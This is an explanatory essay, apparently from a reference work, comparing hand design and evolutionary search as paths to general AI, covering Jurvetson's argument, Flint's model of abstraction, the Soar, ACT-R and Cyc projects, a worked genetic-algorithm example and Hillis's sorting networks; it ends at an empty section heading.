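# Design and evolutionary search as paths to general artificial intelligence

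## Two ways to build a general AI

General artificial intelligence (general AI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. People might build it in two broad ways, usually called design and search. In design, engineers would work out which parts a mind needs, make each part and fit the parts together, roughly as they build an aircraft. In search, they would set up an automatic process that tries a great many candidates and keeps whatever scores well, as natural selection did with animals. This could produce a working system that nobody planned in detail. Most working AI systems use some of each, but people disagree about how well the two mix, and the answer affects how far anyone could predict, repair or control the result.

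### Jurvetson's essay

In 2006 Steve Jurvetson, then managing director of the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, argued that design and evolution are hard to combine. He made the argument briefly in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006) and at greater length on his blog. He asked how anyone would build a really complex system, such as a general AI that exceeded human intelligence. Some technologists favour design, others favour evolutionary algorithms, and a third group hopes to take the best of both. Jurvetson thinks this third group underrates the difficulty, because the two processes "present divergent paths".

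He first says that designed systems are predictable, efficient and under their makers' control, and that engineers can reuse the subsystems elsewhere because they understand them. But he says such systems break easily and, "so far at least", have solved only simple problems. His only evidence for this is that Microsoft's Office 2004 is larger than the human genome.

Evolution has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A simple procedure, repeated across many organisms over a long time, has built up complexity that is robust and adaptable, at least in its usual environment. Jurvetson calls biological evolution the only "existence proof" that an algorithm can produce something more complex than what it started from.

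We may know exactly how we evolved a system and still not know what its parts are doing, a problem Jurvetson calls "subsystem inscrutability." His example is a sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved, which sorted well but whose code was a mystery. Hillis didn't take the time to reverse-engineer it, and Jurvetson adds that doing so would have taught him little about evolved things in general.

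He explains this with Stephen Wolfram's theory of computational equivalence. Roughly, the theory is that most processes that are not obviously simple carry out computations as sophisticated as any others. An observer therefore has no more sophisticated process that could predict their results before they finish. If evolution is like that, the only way to learn what it produces is to run it step by step.

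On this account, an evolved system is a black box. Engineers cannot easily improve its internals, and even dividing it into subsystems takes serious effort. They cannot move a piece into another evolved system until they understand the interfaces between the pieces, unless the two systems evolved together. An evolved general AI would be an alien intelligence, and understanding it might take as much work as scientists now spend on the human brain. Jurvetson doubts that anyone would bother, because each version would be temporary, the knowledge would be of little use, and developers would let the improvement continue. He calls joining the two paths a "grand engineering challenge" and says it is not yet clear whether they can be joined.

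Jurvetson (2010) still held this position in the abstract of a talk at Google, writing that there is "no mathematical shortcut" for taking apart a neural network or an evolved program. He also reported an objection from unnamed participants at a scientific meeting held alongside the talk. They argued that the target of evolution cannot be more complex than the selection pressure, so anyone able to specify the pressure might as well design the thing. Jurvetson granted this for narrow targets such as a sorting program. He was more interested in evolved systems that go beyond their makers, which he described as "by definition, out of control".

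This is an investor's essay, a page or two long, that relies on one worked example and one borrowed theory, so its claims are best treated as hypotheses. Some are also dated. Jurvetson's claim that designed systems had solved only simple problems described the software of 2006.

### Design, search and what lies between

*Design* is building a system from parts whose workings the builder understands, even if someone else made them. For example, an engineer can design with a steel beam ordered from a catalogue as long as they know what load it will bear.

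*Search* is any automatic process that tries or adjusts candidates and keeps what scores better. People decide what counts as a candidate and how to score it, but they don't decide the winning candidate's internal structure.

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidates and scores each one using a rule called the fitness function. The process copies the high scorers with random changes, drops the low scorers and repeats this for many generations. Because the process uses only the scores, the candidates can be anything that a computer can copy, alter and test, such as a program, a circuit or the wiring of a network.

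*Gradient descent* normally works on a single candidate, a neural network, which is a web of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of the connections are numbers called parameters. A second formula, the loss function, measures the network's error. At each step the process calculates, for every parameter at once, in which direction the error falls, and moves the parameter a little that way:

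x<sub>i</sub> → x<sub>i</sub> − α ∂U/∂x<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is one parameter, U is the loss, and the learning rate α sets the step size. Gradient descent computes which direction reduces the loss before changing the parameters, whereas evolutionary search has to try a change to find out whether it helps. Deep learning means using gradient descent to train networks with many layers.

For any system, we can ask who or what chose its structure (the parts and their connections), its parameters, its learning rule (how experience changes the parameters) and the tasks it learned from. The table shows the answers for four cases. One is a hand-coded cognitive architecture, a framework of memories, rules and control steps that people design to support general intelligence. Another is an AI-generating algorithm, which the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed as the alternative to assembling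 a general AI by hand. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) defines it as an algorithm that itself learns the architecture, the learning rule and the training environments.

| | Structure | Parameters | Learning rule | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded cognitive architecture | People | Mostly people; some systems adjust a few of their own | People, if there is one | People, if there are any |
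| Deep learning in 2026 | Mostly people, sometimes automated search | Gradient descent | Mostly people | Mostly people, who choose the data and the scoring; programs generate some tasks |
| AI-generating algorithm | Search | The learning rule that the search has found | Search | The algorithm, which generates its own |
| Biological evolution | Natural selection, by way of growth | Growth, and learning during life | Natural selection | The surroundings, including other organisms |

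Deep learning already combines design and search. People make most of the choices in three of the columns, and search fills the remaining one, the parameters. That column can hold many billions of numbers, and most of what a trained network can do depends on them. An engineer may know every line of the code that defines and trains the network without knowing which parameters let it translate French. Such a system therefore contains both sides of Jurvetson's contrast between the legible and the inscrutable.

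AI-generating algorithms also involve human choices. Clune expects researchers to supply some starting materials, such as the kinds of artificial neuron available and the rule that candidates compete within separate niches. His precedent is biological evolution, in which organisms create challenges for one another. Gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes inside them.

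### Is training a network a kind of evolution?

Jurvetson lists the iterative training of neural networks, alongside genetic programming and artificial life, among the ways engineers have imitated evolution. Clune, whose programme draws on Darwin far more directly, denies that it is an "evolutionary approach" and complains that people keep calling it one. His first reason is that the outer process, which searches over architectures and learning rules, could be evolutionary but could equally be gradient descent or a statistical method such as Bayesian optimisation. His second is that many people in machine learning have written off evolutionary methods, so the label might get the idea dismissed unread. Only the first reason bears on whether the programme is evolutionary, and Clune more or less admits that the second is about marketing.

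Some mathematics supports Jurvetson. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed one of the simplest evolutionary procedures for training a network. Each step adds to every parameter a small random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². If the loss does not rise, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e<sup>−βΔU</sup>, where a larger β means a stricter test, and otherwise goes back to the old network. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, in the limit of small mutations, the network follows gradient descent plus random noise, and the average over many runs follows plain gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2. If the test rejects every change that raises the loss, the network still heads downhill, but the length of its average step no longer depends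 on how steep the slope is. In simulations, they also saw the correspondence with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

So blind trial and error can have the same effect as gradient descent, but this result covers only a single network with a fixed structure. Whitelam and colleagues say that more elaborate schemes, in which networks change their wiring or many parts change together, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Their procedure is search but hardly evolutionary search by the definitions above, because it has no population.

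In the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram avoids the dispute by classing biological evolution and machine learning together as "adaptive processes". "Search" also covers both, and the choice of word matters less than which features of the process an argument depends on. The complaint about inscrutability depends only on nobody having chosen the parts, which is as true of gradient descent as of breeding. A complaint that depended on populations or random mutation would need further argument to apply to deep learning.

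### Office 2004 and the genome

Jurvetson's one piece of evidence about the limits of design, that the human genome is smaller than Microsoft Office, is wrong if taken at face value. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) reports 3,054,815,472 base pairs in a genome without a Y chromosome, and adding the Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion. DNA has four bases, so two bits are enough to record each one, and the whole genome takes up roughly 775 megabytes (MB). Microsoft's installation notes (2004) list 570 MB of required disk space for Office 2004 on a Mac, or 610 MB if the user drags the folder across by hand.

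In a separate post, *Your Genome is Smaller than Microsoft Office*, Jurvetson put the raw genome at 750 MB and his own minimal installation of Office at 486 MB, and expected simple compression to bring the genome below that. It doesn't, because DNA compresses poorly. Even with a specialised program, *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) reduced the complete human genome only to about 539 MB, the best result on the standard benchmark at that date. That is smaller than Microsoft's figure but larger than Jurvetson's. The comparison is also unfair because it compresses the genome but not Office.

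His other route works better. Much of the genome may do nothing useful, and he estimated that about 60 MB would remain without that part. Biologists estimate the useful share by looking for constraint, meaning stretches of DNA where natural selection has removed changes. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) gives a share equal to about 64 MB. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) gives a higher share of about 13%, or about 100 MB. Both figures are far smaller than Office, though a fair comparison would also leave out the parts of Office that do nothing useful, such as the stock photographs in its sample documents.

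Even a correct comparison would prove little, because file size is a poor measure of complexity. A small South Pacific fern has the largest known genome, at 160 billion base pairs, according to Scientific American's *Tiny Fern Has World’s Largest Genome*. At two bits per base pair, that is 40 gigabytes, about seventy times the size of Office. Among organisms whose cells have nuclei, genome size varies more than 100,000-fold and does not track apparent complexity, a mismatch biologists call the C-value paradox.

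Theorists have a more careful measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then stops. No procedure can compute it exactly, and it too would mislead here, since random noise scores about as high as any string of the same length. It also ignores the work of running the program. Jurvetson makes much the same point in the comments under his post. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, far more than the genome could list one by one. It grows and experience prunes it, whereas Office is installed from a disc. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether designed software is simple, but it does illustrate how much a short set of instructions can produce, given time and a rich environment.

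### Four claims in one argument

Jurvetson presents the divergence of the two paths as a single thought. It contains at least four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *Nobody can read the parts of an evolved system.* Jurvetson's own wording is milder than this. He expects reading to be possible but about as laborious as brain science, and he expects the findings to teach little about the next evolved system.

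2. *Nobody can separate the parts or transplant them.* To move a part, an engineer has to know where it ends and what passes across its boundary. Jurvetson makes an exception for systems that evolved together.

3. *There is no shortcut to predicting what evolution yields.* In 2010 Jurvetson explained this with Rule 30, a one-line recipe that turns each row of black and white cells into the next. Anyone can describe the thousandth row in a few words ("row 1,000 of Rule 30"), but he knows of no way to produce it with much less work than running the recipe. He uses the same phrase, "no shortcut", for the analysis of a finished network, which is a different problem from forecasting what a search will find.

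4. *Designed structure and search obstruct each other.* A reader of the 2006 essay suggested making evolution work within interfaces that people had laid down, so that the product would be easier to follow. Jurvetson replied that he wanted to think about it. He wondered whether each walled-off block would merely improve itself locally, and whether search could achieve enough if a designer had to specify the blocks in advance.

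Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. A part may be movable without being fully understood, since surgeons transplant kidneys without knowing what every cell in them does (though donor and patient belong to the same species, which is the exception Jurvetson allows). Patient study might explain a finished system even if nobody could have predicted it. And design might hinder search even if every evolved part were easy to understand, because boundaries that suit a human reader may exclude the solutions that work best.

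## How a general AI would be designed by hand

To design a general AI, engineers would need parts they understood well enough to build with. In 2020, Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, proposed a model of how people get such parts in ordinary engineering. The model includes an account of what understanding a part involves, which Jurvetson takes for granted in his essay.

### Construction and factorization

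Flint thinks design alternates between two activities. *Construction* means putting existing materials together until something works. *Factorization* means dividing the result into pieces and shaping each piece so that it has a short, correct description. For example, a programmer might begin with one long function that fetches some records, repairs the dates in them and prints a table. Once it runs, the programmer moves the date repair into a separate function, with the note "takes a date in any common format and returns it as year, month, day" above it. People can then use that function without having to remember how it works.

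Flint calls the combination of a piece and its description an abstraction layer. The description has to be simple, and accurate enough that people can treat the piece as if it were that simple without harm or unpleasant surprises. For example, a catalogue describes a steel beam by its load rating.

On this model, a whole system is comprehensible if it comes with such a description and consists of parts that are comprehensible in the same way, joined by only a limited amount of "glue". A car, for example, comes with a simple account of how to drive it, the engine comes with another, and the parts of the engine have their own. Because the glue is limited, someone checking the car level by level never has to keep more than a fixed amount in mind.

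The loop can fail in two ways. If people construct too much without factorizing, they get tangled code that nobody can describe, and further work slows to trial and error. If they factorize too early, they draw up an elaborate scheme of components before building anything, and the descriptions turn out to be wrong, because engineers learn how their materials behave by building with them. Premature factorization is a particular danger for general AI. The designers of the first cognitive architectures had no working example to take apart, so they had to guess what the parts of a mind were.

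### Where trust in a part comes from

Flint's main example is a program that must sort any list of whole numbers, when a single wrong output would kill people. One option is to train a neural network. The conditions for training are ideal because the right answer is always known and a computer can generate unlimited examples. But even if the network passes every test, the tests only include lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, so passing them doesn't guarantee that it will sort longer lists or larger numbers correctly.

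The other option is to write the algorithm. Merge sort, a standard method, splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the two halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Merging two sorted lists this way always gives a sorted list, and a list of one number is already sorted. So the method works for two numbers, then for three, and so on for lists of any length, including those nobody has tried. This argument is possible only because the merging step has an exact description that holds whatever the rest of the program is doing.

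Flint says that if he had to vouch for the network, he would examine it piece by piece, write down what each piece seemed to compute, and check whether the pieces added up to a correct sorting method. Whether a sorter is designed or trained, his trust depends on its parts having accurate descriptions rather than on human authorship. A designer has such parts from the start, whereas someone who trains a network has to find them afterwards, if they exist.

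One reader objected that the example unfairly favors design. He said he would choose a network that had passed millions of tests over a person sorting by hand, provided that the lists in actual use resembled the test lists. He added that nobody should build a system in which one sorting error is fatal. Flint granted that requiring perfect sorting was unrealistic, but replied that an advanced AI would have to meet some conditions every time, and that tests from the outside cannot establish this. The reader's point holds for most parts of most machines, where a low error rate and a backup are good enough. The example also favors design because a sorted list has an exact definition, while nobody has a comparable definition of understanding a sentence.

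### Soar on a small task

Cognitive architectures are the most direct attempts to work out the parts of a mind and build them. One of the oldest, Soar, dates from the early 1980s. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022), by Soar's co-creator John Laird, its main hypothesis is that the mind has enough regularities above the level of neurons for engineers to capture what it does. If so, they can build a mind mostly out of symbols and rules, without copying the brain.

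The Soar manual explains the system with a toy task. Three blocks, A, B and C, stand on a table. Soar has to build a tower with C at the bottom, B in the middle and A on top, moving one block at a time.

Soar's *working memory* holds the current situation as three-part statements, each giving an object, an attribute and a value. One statement might record that object B1 has the name A, and another that B1 is on top of the table. The labels are arbitrary, and Soar would run just as well if the programmer chose different ones. If-then rules add inferences, for example that a block with nothing on it is clear. Soar withdraws an inference as soon as it stops being true.

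The next step is *proposing*, in which rules propose every operator that fits the situation. An operator is an action Soar could take, in this case moving one block to one place. When all three blocks are clear on the table, there are six operators, since each block could go on top of either of the others.

*Selecting* uses further rules that compare the proposed operators and record preferences such as "reject this one" or "this one is better than that one". A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to pick an operator. In the manual's version of the task, all six moves are equally preferred, so Soar picks one at random.

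*Applying* the chosen operator changes working memory. If Soar moves B onto C, rules delete the statement that B is on the table and add the statement that B is on C. C is then no longer clear. The cycle starts again from the new situation.

Suppose the programmer leaves out the preference that allows a random choice. Soar then has six candidates and no basis for choosing, which is called an *impasse*. It creates a subgoal (Laird now prefers the word "substate"), a separate workspace for deciding among the six moves. There it runs the same cycle of proposing, selecting and applying. If the programmer has given it rules for simulating moves, it can look ahead from each one. Moving B onto C leaves one more move, A onto B, while any other first move leaves at least two. The subgoal yields a preference for moving B onto C, which breaks the tie, and Soar discards the workspace.

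Soar also learns from this through a mechanism called chunking, which traces back through the reasoning in the subgoal, finds which facts about the original situation the result depended on, and makes them the conditions of a new rule. In this case the rule would be roughly "if the goal is this tower, C is on the table, and B and C are clear, prefer moving B onto C". The next time this situation arises, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

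Anyone who knows Soar can read a rule that it has learned by chunking and trace where the rule came from, so learning does not have to make a system unreadable. Learned rules stay readable because they reuse the terms that the programmer supplied. This also limits them, since chunking can only condense reasoning that the agent could already do. Soar also has a more search-like kind of learning, in which rewards adjust numbers attached to operators. It uses those numbers only when its other preferences leave the choice open, so a handwritten rule against collisions applies from the first day, whatever the numbers are.

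The largest system built with Soar, TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules and flew the full range of US tactical air missions for fixed-wing aircraft in simulation. Another, Rosie, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English. Laird rated Soar, his own work, on 15 capabilities that a humanlike agent should have. He gave it a "yes" on eight, a "partial" on five and a "no" on two, which were a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He says that a harsher judge would change many of the yeses to partials, because showing an ability on several tasks doesn't prove that it extends to all of them.

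After 40 years of work on the Soar cognitive architecture, John Laird writes that it still feels as if essential elements are missing. Above all, he misses an ability to "bootstrap", or grow from the architecture and some innate knowledge into a capable agent across many tasks. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, doesn't get far without a person closely guiding it. Soar's designers can describe every module they have built, but they haven't been able to work out from those descriptions which module is absent.

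### A formula for memory

ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture, is meant mainly to model how people think, whereas Soar is meant for building capable agents. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) finds that the two still have similar structures, each with a working memory, a store of rules and a store of facts. ACT-R's working memory is much smaller, limited to a fixed set of slots called buffers, so it constantly has to fetch facts from long-term memory.

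That raises the question of which fact to fetch when several would fit. ACT-R settles it partly by a number called base-level activation, which estimates how likely a memory is to be useful from how recently and how often the system has used it:

B = ln(Σ t<sub>j</sub><sup>−d</sup>)

Here t<sub>j</sub> is the time since the j-th use, and d, normally 0.5, sets how fast the effect of each use fades. If the system used a memory 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the recent use contributes 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.316, and the older one contributes 100<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.100. Their sum is 0.416, and the activation is its natural logarithm, about −0.88. If the system does not use the memory for another 90 seconds, the activation falls to about −1.76. Each new use adds a term to the sum and raises the activation again.

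Soar has since adopted the same measure, and a second one that raises the activation of memories linked to whatever is in working memory. An agent that has just been thinking about a river is therefore more likely to retrieve the riverbank sense of "bank" than the financial one. The mechanism could be moved between architectures because it has a short, exact description. Jurvetson says designed parts allow this kind of reuse and evolved parts don't. However, the formula covers only retrieval, not how an agent acquires the right facts.

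### Writing down common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, as statements in formal logic. He spent most of his career on this problem, and Cyc is the longest attempt of its kind. Its statements are facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. For instance, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

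In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. After about a decade of work, he reported in *CYC* (1995) that the project had taken a person-century. His team had covered roughly 100,000 general concepts and written about a million axioms by hand, from which Cyc had inferred millions more. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* gives the totals after 40 years as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

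Cyc's handwritten knowledge was only supposed to prime a "knowledge pump", according to a passage of Liu's essay reproduced in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). Cyc would then start learning by reading ordinary text and carry out its own scientific experiments. The published totals suggest that this didn't happen. By 1995 the team had written about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and the average over the whole 40 years was about 15,000 assertions per person-year. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but the figure should have risen by far more than half if Cyc had begun to learn on its own.

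Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and the Cleveland Clinic tried it in medical research, according to WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). A document leaked by Edward Snowden suggests that the US National Security Agency used Cyc to look for terrorist threats in international communications. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that, 31 years after work on Cyc started, its makers said it was ready for commercial use.

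Cyc's defenders base their argument on its transparency. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written shortly before Lenat's death, Lenat and Marcus argued that a system like Cyc can show every step of even a long argument and document the source of the knowledge used in each step. They contrasted this with language models, which produce plausible text that may be false. They wanted to combine Cyc with language models and did not propose it as a general AI by itself.

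Later assessments of Cyc are less favorable. Liu calls it a failure and finds no evidence that it has general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is much more sympathetic to Cyc's aims, but describes its reception outside Lenat's company, Cycorp, as lukewarm, and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. Wolfram's obituary for Lenat, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic* (2023), admits that Wolfram never managed to use Cyc, and calls it a "magnificent experiment" whose lesson was that capturing the world takes more than logic.

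That admission points to a weakness in all of these judgments. Cycorp kept Cyc to itself, so outsiders could not test its knowledge or find out where it failed. Cyc is good evidence that 2,000 person-years of writing rules did not produce a general AI, but not of why. The cause could be the use of logic as a language, the choice of what to write, or the lack of any contact with the physical world.

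### Fifty modules and their combinations

Few people now try to write a mind's knowledge by hand, because learning from data has proved much more effective. But Clune argues that most AI researchers are still designing by hand, except that they now design the learning system instead of the knowledge. He calls this the "manual" path and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as attention, planning or a memory that the network can write to. In the second, somebody puts them all together. He says nearly all researchers work on the first phase without mentioning the second. He lists almost 60 candidate blocks and calls the list "very partial".

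Clune gives three reasons why combining the building blocks would be hard. There are a great many ways to combine them. A version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. The finished machine would also have dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, most of them trained networks that are black boxes, so when it failed nobody would know which part to fix. He also doubts that science is organised for such a project, because universities and laboratories reward small teams for publishing several papers a year, and combining the blocks might take an effort like the Apollo programme.

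Suppose that a general AI needs 50 modules. There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs that could interfere with one another. If each module comes in three variants, there are 3<sup>50</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, ways to choose one variant of each. A computer that tested a billion combinations every second would need more than 20 million years to try them all.

Engineers don't test every combination, though, and Flint's model explains why they don't have to. If every module worked as described regardless of its neighbours, the team could test each module's variants separately, which would take 150 tests. If modules affected one another only in pairs, the team would have to test nine combinations for each pair, or 11,025 in all, which is tedious but feasible. The astronomical number of tests is needed only if modules can disrupt one another in ways that no smaller test reveals. So the difficulty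 of the second phase depends on whether the modules still work as described when combined. Clune expects that often they won't. He points out that the most ambitious combinations up to 2019 used only around six to thirteen blocks, and even then the researchers could not work out how much each block contributed.

Clune concedes that the manual path might need only a few building blocks rather than hundreds. Physicists have several times thought they needed many separate pieces of theory and then found a simpler theory that replaced them, and the same could happen in AI. Large language models support this to some extent, because their designers use a fairly short list of components, including attention, and repeat them many times. But Clune adds that if a few simple blocks can learn everything else, this would look more like his own approach than like manual engineering. That classification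 makes it rather hard for the manual path to win, even though people would still have chosen and combined those few blocks by hand.

### Designed architectures in 2025 and 2026

Soar and ACT-R are both still in use. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) describes the current version of Soar as the product of more than 30 years' work and still gradually changing. The paper examines how well language models can translate ACT-R and Soar models, which otherwise requires a specialist. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model writes Soar's rules from a description in plain language. The test case was the water-jug problem, a textbook puzzle about measuring an exact amount of water with jugs of the wrong sizes, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work for agents that need thousands of rules. If the method did scale, it would reduce the labour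 that held Cyc back, and people could still read the resulting rules.

OpenCog Hyperon, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is a newer framework with broader aims. It combines logical reasoning, neural networks and evolutionary search through a shared store of knowledge, so it has mixed design and search from the outset. None of these projects has come close to handling the range of tasks that the leading language models can.

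The ideas behind the old architectures are used more widely than the architectures themselves. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as the pattern for organising agents built around a language model. People design a working memory for the current task, separate long-term stores for facts, past experiences and skills, and a cycle in which the agent proposes possible actions, weighs them and carries one out. The language model does most of the proposing and weighing, which handwritten rules do in Soar.

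Putting a language model inside a designed agent solves several of the problems on Laird's list. Soar agents never learned to handle unrestricted language and had no large body of common sense, and a language model supplies a good deal of both. But the central part of the agent is then something nobody designed. Flint says it is easy to make an abstraction layer out of a network that tells cats from dogs, because "put in a picture, get back a label" is a simple and fairly accurate description of it. The network is still not comprehensible, because nobody can divide it into parts that have descriptions of their own. The same is true of the language model. Engineers can inspect what the agent stored and which action it chose, but they don't understand how the model made that choice.

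### Boats, software and selection

All of this assumes that design is a different process from evolution, but Edward Lee argues in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* that for software it mostly isn't. Lee disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks that human minds and culture evolved but treats software as the standard example of "top-down intelligent design". Dennett's example is an elevator control program, in which an engineer has foreseen every contingency and specified every response.

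Lee replies that elevator controllers are unusually simple and that nobody planned Wikipedia or a banking system that way. Such systems developed through decades of revision and many failures, as programmers combined and altered modules that other people had written. The languages and tools they used had also survived a long competition. Even the early internet protocols, which Dennett cites as intelligently designed, came out of a series of failed experiments.

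Lee uses one of Dennett's own examples against him. The French philosopher Alain wrote that Breton fishermen copy their boats from other boats. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and one could say that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee thinks users shape software in much the same way. He accepts that programmers think about what they are doing, and he calls the overall process "facilitated" evolution, a mixture of selection and deliberate design.

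This is convincing as history, and it undermines the idea that design means carrying out a plan from start to finish. But it doesn't remove the distinction that matters for general AI. Flint accepts that designers use trial and error, but he argues that they produce an explanation together with the part. A Breton boatbuilder, by contrast, can copy whichever boats come back without an account of why they float. When Flint's own code fails a test, he says, he nearly always learns about a general kind of failure he hadn't foreseen, and he corrects both the code and his account of it.

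Flint tried to check this by watching himself write a small program, stopping every ten minutes over about five hours to note what he was doing. At one point a cloud service returned an error that normally means "access forbidden". He spent some time looking for a fault in his login, until he found by experiment that the service gave the same error for projects that didn't exist yet. This corrected his belief about how the service worked, and he could use the new belief in whatever he wrote next. He noticed very little that felt like searching through alternatives. His account covers only one person writing one easy program, as he more or less says himself, and he allows that some kind of search may have been happening below his awareness.

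Lee's own examples fit Flint's account surprisingly well. Programmers can combine modules written by strangers because the modules come with descriptions of what they do, and a module that nobody can work out how to use is unlikely to spread. Selection among modules therefore depends on whether people can understand them as well as on whether they work. Whether a boat survives at sea does not depend on whether people understand it, and a fitness function does not favour designs that people can understand unless someone includes that as a criterion.

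## How evolutionary search works

In its full form, evolutionary search has six steps:

1. Make a population of candidates, usually at random.
2. Score every candidate with the fitness function.
3. Select the high scorers as parents and drop the rest.
4. Build new candidates by joining part of one parent to part of another (crossover).
5. Make small random changes to some of the new candidates (mutation).
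6. Go back to step 2 with the new population, and stop when the scores stop rising or the time runs out.

Many versions leave out crossover. When the candidates are programs, a language model can propose changes to replace the random edits. *AGAR* (2026) credits this with making the approach competitive on real algorithm design problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind.

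### Two generations by hand

Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and has five things to choose from: a tent (5 kg, worth 10 points), a stove (3 kg, 7 points), food (4 kg, 8 points), a camera (2 kg, 3 points) and a book (1 kg, 1 point). A candidate is a row of five digits, one for each item in that order, with 1 for "pack it" and 0 for "leave it". Its score is the total points of the packed items, or zero if they weigh more than 10 kg.

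| Generation | Candidate | Load | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10001 | tent, book | 6 kg | 11 |
| 1 | 01010 | stove, camera | 5 kg | 10 |
| 1 | 00101 | food, book | 5 kg | 9 |
| 1 | 11100 | tent, stove, food | 12 kg | 0 |
| 2 | 10001 | tent, book | 6 kg | 11 |
| 2 | 01010 | stove, camera | 5 kg | 10 |
| 2 | 10010 | tent, camera | 7 kg | 13 |
| 2 | 01101 | stove, food, book | 8 kg | 16 |
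| 3 | 01101 | stove, food, book | 8 kg | 16 |
| 3 | 10010 | tent, camera | 7 kg | 13 |
| 3 | 10101 | tent, food, book | 10 kg | 19 |
| 3 | 01110 | stove, food, camera | 9 kg | 18 |

The first four candidates are random. The search keeps the best two, 10001 and 01010, cuts both after the second digit and swaps the ends, which gives 10010 and 01001. A mutation then flips the third digit of 01001, giving 01101. In the next round, the best two are 01101 and 10010. The same cut and swap gives 01010 and 10101, and a mutation turns 01010 into 01110. The best score rises from 11 to 16 to 19 without anyone reasoning about camping.

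The best possible load is the tent, stove and camera (11010), which scores 20. Changing any one digit of 10101 lowers its score, so a search that accepted only one-digit changes that improved the score would stop there, at a *local optimum*. In this example, the search escapes through a load that scores zero. Crossing 10101 with 01110 after the first digit gives 11110, which is too heavy, and a mutation then has to remove the food to produce 11010.

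### Hillis's sorting networks

Danny Hillis, whose evolved sorting program was Jurvetson's example of a mystery, used a much larger version of this procedure to look for short sorting networks (*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, 1990). A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which looks at the numbers in two particular positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Sorting four numbers takes five comparisons. For 16 numbers, mathematicians had reduced the list to 65 comparisons in 1962, 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, a researcher named Green found a network with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

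Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations on a computer with one processor for each network. The fitness function was the percentage of test inputs that a network sorted correctly, estimated from a random sample. The better half of each generation mated with near neighbours on a grid. Each candidate carried two copies of its instructions, as animals do, and where the copies differed, the network used both comparisons. A network could therefore have from 60 to 120 comparisons, which let the search pass through longer networks on its way to shorter ones.

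The best network from these runs had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 result. Hillis found that the population settled early on a few decent designs and couldn't improve them without first making them worse. He also found that after a few generations nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones.

Hillis addressed this by evolving the tests as well. A second population consisted of "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 test inputs, which scored a point for every input that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, the tests that exposed it multiplied. These runs were faster and gave consistently better results, and the best network had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

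Hillis also started every candidate with the same 32 comparisons that begin most of the shortest known networks. His result shows that evolution could nearly match the best human work on a small, exactly defined problem when people supplied about half of the answer. *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks* later reported networks for larger inputs that beat half a century of published results, but the researchers helped the search there too, by first using the symmetry of the problem to break it into easier pieces.

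Anyone can check such a sorting network completely without understanding how it works. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, so 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, tests are enough to verify a network with 16 inputs. Flint's objection to trusting a sorter based on tests doesn't apply here, because the length of the list is fixed.

Evolving the tests does not always solve the problem. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) count Hillis's experiment among several impressive successes, but warn that such arms races often settle into a mediocre stalemate, cycle through the same strategies, or end with one side so far ahead that the other cannot improve by competing against it.

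### Why a direct score for intelligence fails

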